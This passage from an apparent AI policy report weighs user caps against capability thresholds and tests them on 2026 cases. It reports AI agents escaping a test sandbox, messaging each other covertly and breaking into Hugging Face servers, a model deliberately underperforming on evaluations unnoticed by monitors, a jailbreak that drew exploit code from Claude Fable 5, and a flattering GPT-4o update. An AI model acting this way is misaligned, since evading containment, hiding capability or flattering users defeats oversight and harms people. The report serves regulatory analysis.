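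Some of the French firms that reported 49 employees may have had a fiftieth they didn't report, and developers could likewise underreport their users if a cap relies on their own counts. Apart from misreporting, the French case probably overstates the problem for the most popular AI services. A developer that expects 64 million users won't stop at one million to save $5 million a year. It would be more tempted to split its user count. The developers that deliberately stay small will mostly be ones that expected to end up just above the cap.

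Graduated duties reduce the incentive to stop growing at the cap. If the same $5 million of costs came in five steps of $1 million at different numbers of users, with one step at the cap, only developers expecting between 1 million and 1.1 million users would gain by stopping there. Small clusters of developers might also form below the other steps.

Banking regulators also ease the jump in requirements by giving firms time to comply. Since July 2026, Australian banks have moved into higher tiers at A$30 billion and A$300 billion in total assets, and APRA automatically gives them 12 months to adjust when they move up. Banks of that size grow much more slowly than a chatbot that doubles its users every month, which would be 4,096 times larger after a year if it could keep up that pace. An AI law could allow a transition period for duties such as a yearly audit, but the freeze and the safety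 review have to begin at the cap.

### What full authorisation of AI would involve

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the US government test frontier models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

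The department would test each model with attacks at least as strong as those it expected from real adversaries, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer could not deploy a covered model or publish its weights without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum would ruin a small laboratory, but it would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a day.

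On this description, a developer has to take part in the tests, but the model doesn't have to reach any particular result. The bill is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to the full authorisation that a staged exemption needs. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including options for licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Because the bill's only trigger is a compute threshold, it also wouldn't cover a model that was trained with less compute than that but had more users than a cap allowed.

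Drug regulation goes further. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has tested the drug in trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the results. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*, in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation and makes the licence depend at least partly on it. They argue that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for several reasons.

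AI products are harder to authorise than drugs, partly because they are harder to define. A pill has the same ingredients after approval, but a developer may update a chatbot every few weeks, and customers may connect it to new tools. AI's harms are also more uncertain, so an experimenter may not know which outcomes to measure. The risks can spread, as they would if somebody stole the model's weights and passed them on. Finally, several companies may share responsibility, because one trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application.

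Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these obstacles to approval. A staged exemption might provide some of that experience, but it's a poor substitute for a drug trial because the first million users of a chatbot have chosen it themselves, whereas trial patients are usually assigned at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. For harms such as emotional dependence, the regulator could ask the developer to admit people from the waiting list at random and compare them with those still waiting.

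An authorisation could deal with updates by covering a named version with stated safeguards and tools. The regulator and the developer would agree in advance which changes the developer could make alone and which would need another review. Fixing a spelling error in a chatbot's instructions shouldn't need a review, but letting the chatbot make bank transfers probably should.

The exemption's duty to report incidents should also continue after authorisation. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, likewise wants lawmakers to combine testing before release with reporting of harmful events.

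### Stopping a model that people already use

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. On June 12, the company received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

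The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The article advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to either model, including tools that switched to the latest model automatically.

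Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, but the company understood it to be about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reported that Amazon researchers had found a method that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that less capable models could find the same flaws. Whether or not the order was justified, it came after the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards before release. A regulator that had approved the model based on those tests would still have needed a way to respond to the new report.

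Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Fable 5 began returning to users the next day, 19 days after the directive.

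A developer can therefore shut off a closed model within hours, but stopping only part of its use takes preparation. Before granting full authorisation, a regulator could require the developer to show that it can cut off particular countries, customers or functions without disabling the rest. The developer could also keep an older approved model ready for customers who would otherwise lose an important service. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so many customers had something to switch to. The order should describe the danger as precisely as secrecy allows, so that the developer knows what to fix.

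Proposals also differ on who should be able to give such an order. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported on a draft from Anthropic under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

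Anthropic has an interest in making suspension difficult. If its account of the June report is accurate, the government would have struggled to meet the draft's standard, because the flaws were minor and other models could find them. A judge would protect developers against vague or political orders. But a regulator might have good reason to pause a model during an investigation, before there is proof that a catastrophe is imminent. For a model that has outgrown its exemption, it would be safer to let the regulator stop new sign-ups or a particular function immediately, and to require a judge's approval within days if the order shuts the model down for existing users.

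## Checking a design against real cases

A drafter who has chosen a cap, a capability threshold and entry conditions can test the design against past events. The drafter assumes the law was in force at the time, works out when it would have required full authorisation, and compares that date with the date of the harm or the release.

The comparison below uses three simple rules:

- Under the volume-only rule, a model needs full authorisation once it has 100,000 monthly users outside the company that developed it. An update counts as the same model.
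- Under the capability-only rule, a model needs full authorisation, even for internal use, once tests can't rule out that it is Critical for cyberattacks on OpenAI's scale. A comparable ability to help with biological or chemical weapons has the same effect.
- Under the combined rule, a model needs full authorisation if it meets either of those conditions, or if its developer wants to publish the weights. It can't have outside users until somebody has tested it.

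| Case | Volume only | Capability only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Never | Probably not before the break-in | Probably not before the break-in |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not while few people have access | Before release, if tests can't rule out Critical | Before release, if tests can't rule out Critical |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, September 2026 | Soon after release | 27 days before release | 27 days before release |
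| A developer publishes the weights of a leading model, 2026 | After publication, if at all | Before publication, if tests can't rule out Critical | Before publication |
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In 2024, but not for the update | Never | In 2024, but not for the update |

All of these cases involve harm or a recognised danger, so a drafter can use them to find what a rule would miss, but not how many harmless products it would delay. The drafter should also test the rules on ordinary products, such as a translation app.

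### A break-in with no customers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and over several days they broke into servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later.

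A volume-only rule fails here at any cap. The research model had no customers, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

How well the capability-only rule works here depends on its threshold. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the break-in, as High rather than Critical, and describes the research model as comparable to Sol in scale. A rule that applied only at Critical would probably have come too late. A rule that applied at High and covered internal use would have required OpenAI to get authorisation before the test.

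Even then, the law would have needed a presumption about how capable new models are. The agents escaped during a test that developers use to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a rule that depended on the test's result would not have applied until after the break-in. Agents had also begun leaving each other unauthorised messages during training, on May 12. A regulator could presume that an unfinished model is at least as capable as the developer's existing models of similar size until tests show otherwise.

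OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives its customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These are the company's own findings, and METR's investigators did not set out to verify them. But they suggest that OpenAI had tied its strongest safeguards to outside use, as a user cap does, which left the more dangerous activity less protected.

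OpenAI has since changed the trigger. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in testing, even if nobody outside the company will ever use it. For models like Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

Earlier reporting might also have helped. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. A staged exemption that required reports of near misses would not have covered this, because a developer that never plans to release a model has no reason to apply for the exemption. The law would have to place the reporting duty on the developer itself.

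### Would a cap on agents have stopped it?

Someone who favours volume limits could reply that the cap was on the wrong quantity. The law could instead limit the number of running agents or the total computation they use, including internal use.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives figures for testing this idea. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

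Suppose the law had capped each developer at 1,000 agents running at once. To run more, OpenAI would have needed authorisation before the test reached full size, so this cap passes the timing check that a user cap fails. It is less clear whether the cap would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could still have run 1,000 agents without authorisation.

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, about 6% joined the unauthorised exchange. The same share of 1,000 agents would be 60, and about 35 of them would have joined the attack. A group that small might have failed, since METR found that the agents together achieved things none could have managed alone, or it might only have taken longer. In the first few hours of the exchange, a little over 50 agents sent more than 1,000 messages.

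A developer can also stay within a limit on how many agents run at once by running them in successive groups, say 20 groups of 1,000. If an early group leaves messages where a later group can find them, the later group can continue the work. Something like this happened on July 10 and 11, when more agents joined as OpenAI launched new sets.

A much lower cap on agents would delay the safety testing that a capability threshold depends on for evidence. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, so ten attempts at each would require 8,980 runs. With 50 agents at a time, this would take 180 rounds, or about six months if each round lasted a day.

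Total computation is a worse measure for this purpose. A company that trains frontier models uses so much every day that a limit low enough to cover one cybersecurity test would cover nearly everything else the company did. Like the research-spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, such a limit would still leave the regulator to decide which projects needed stronger containment. Computation per agent may be more useful, because OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

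A count of agents makes more sense as a trigger for checks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, uses quantities this way. Companies that sign it agree to run quick evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life, including development. They can define those points by training compute, user access or the computation a model uses to answer, among other measures. A law on internal use could similarly require any developer with more than 1,000 tool-using agents to show that it had tested their isolation and was monitoring them. That would address the gap in OpenAI's safeguards without stopping the test.

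### Restricting access after a capability finding

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it made this decision because of a large increase in capabilities. Instead, it let a limited set of partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

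That makes about 200 organisations, but the volume-only rule depends on the number of users. With 400 users in each organisation, Mythos Preview would have 80,000 users and stay exempt, but with 600 it would have 120,000 and need full authorisation, even though the extra users would work for the same vetted organisations. The rule would also have let Anthropic give the model to 99,000 strangers without any checks. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, as assumed earlier, there would be about a 10% chance that those strangers included at least one.

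The capability-only rule would have applied before release if tests could not rule out the Critical level on OpenAI's scale. Whether they could is a matter of judgement, because Anthropic uses its own thresholds. Anthropic also said that its safety policy had not required the restricted release, so a law that copied only the policy's formal thresholds might have let the company release the model to everyone, even though it thought that unwise. The case supports acting on a capability finding, but it also shows that this approach depends heavily on specifying the right capability in advance.

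The date is clearer for Astra. The capability-only rule would have applied on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, 27 days before the model's release on September 3. OpenAI also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The volume-only rule would have applied only after release, though probably very soon, because OpenAI offered the model widely.

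According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restricted advanced cybersecurity work more tightly than Astra's other functions, with access going first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. A cap that counted every Astra user would have stopped the release, even though most users could not use the most dangerous abilities. A cap that counted only people with advanced cyber access would have allowed it, but a drafter would need to know that those abilities were dangerous before deciding to count their users separately, and in this case that knowledge came from tests.

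Tests can also miss abilities that a model hides. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without monitors noticing, when researchers pushed it to do so. That doesn't show that Astra hid anything in the tests that led to its classification, and those tests found Critical ability anyway. The result is more worrying for a future model that appears to fall just below the threshold.

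A capability threshold also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI put both models in a simulation with tempting targets outside their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets much more often than Sol. The results may differ because the tests were different. Drafters therefore have reason to require tests of behaviour as well as capability, and not to rely on one reassuring simulation alone.

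#### Staged access in the EU code

The EU code treats restricted access as a safeguard. Its examples of safety measures include "staging the access to the model". A developer can do this by initially admitting only vetted users, initially withholding the weights, or "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". The list also includes filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse certain requests.

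Gradual expansion based on monitoring closely resembles the rising caps in a staged exemption. But a company that signs the code must complete a full assessment of systemic risk before it puts a model on the market, however few customers it plans to admit. It can then stage access as one way to make the remaining risk acceptable.

The code therefore supports using a cap alongside a capability assessment, not as a replacement for one. It also contains little about small developers, because its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to European Commission guidance, the chapter concerns a small number of companies with the most advanced models. A staged exemption would have to deal with many companies that the code leaves out.

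### A leading model with published weights

Suppose a company publishes the weights of one of the most capable open models of 2026. Large hosts report 60,000 users between them, but other people run private copies, and nobody knows whether the true total is 70,000 or 300,000.

On the reported figures, the volume-only rule applies with a cap of 50,000 but not with a cap of 100,000. Even at the lower cap, it applies only after people have downloaded the model, and freezing the hosts' user numbers won't affect private copies. Lowering the cap therefore makes the rule apply earlier without giving the regulator much more control. For the regulator to act in time, the law would have to treat publication itself as unlimited deployment, which would make the trigger the form of release instead of a count.

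The capability-only rule can apply before publication, but the result depends on which version the testers examine. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Testers who examined the published version, with its safety training intact, would therefore learn little about what an attacker could get from the model.

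The line may also need to be lower for a model with published weights than for one on the developer's own servers. In the earlier example of laboratory problems, the line was 65%, which is 15 percentage points below the dangerous score of 80%. That margin can be enough for a hosted model because its developer can test it again as tools improve. Published weights may stay in use for years, and if improvements over that time could add 30 points, the line should be 50%.

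The choice between High and Critical also matters for open models. An open model that trails the best closed ones might be below Critical when it is published, and nobody could withdraw it if it later reached that level with better tools. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Setting the threshold at High would send more open models to review before publication, but it would also delay some that would never have caused trouble.

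The combined rule applies before publication whatever the test results are, because publishing the weights is one of its conditions. The user cap plays no part in this. The reviewer must still decide whether to allow publication, and where the concern is weapons or cyberattacks, that decision will depend mostly on what the model can do.

A mistaken approval can also affect other models. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model than one anyone can download. But one company's decision to publish could then reduce the protection that other companies must give their models.

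### An update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised bad ideas and, as OpenAI later acknowledged, encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The capability-only rule would never have applied, because a model needs no dangerous capability to flatter people. Lowering the threshold from Critical to High would not help, and neither would better tests of whether a model can help with weapons. This case is the strongest one against relying on capability thresholds alone. The harm to each person might be small, or serious for someone in a mental health crisis, and the total harm depends on how many people use the model.

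The volume-only rule would have required full authorisation in 2024, soon after GPT-4o's launch, but that review would have covered the model as it was then. If an update counts as the same model, OpenAI could have released the version that flattered users to everyone a year later without seeking authorisation again.

The conclusion changes if a major update restarts the user count. OpenAI could then have given the new version to at most 100,000 people at first. If 400 million would otherwise have received it, the cap would have reduced the number exposed by a factor of 4,000, far more than any capability threshold would have.

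It is less certain that the trial would have uncovered the problem. In its May 2025 account of the mistake, OpenAI said that ordinary tests had looked good and that people in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release checked for flattery. OpenAI also suspected that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training had contributed to the problem. A regulator that judged the first 100,000 users' experience by their satisfaction might have raised the cap, because people often enjoy flattery.

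A direct test would have been an easier way to find the problem. Suppose the old version endorsed an obviously bad plan in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%. A few hundred test conversations with each version would show the difference before any customer saw the update. But somebody has to think of the test first, and a cap can limit the damage from problems that nobody has thought of.

The EU code partly covers this kind of change. If a developer has reason to think an update materially undermines its safety case, for example by changing how the model tends to behave, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the update. But the developer makes that judgement, and OpenAI had seen little reason for concern. A law could instead require a short set of behavioural tests for every major update to a widely used model, and a staged release even if the update passes. The stages would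 have to rely on daily figures, since the GPT-4o update was released and withdrawn before a monthly user report would have been due.
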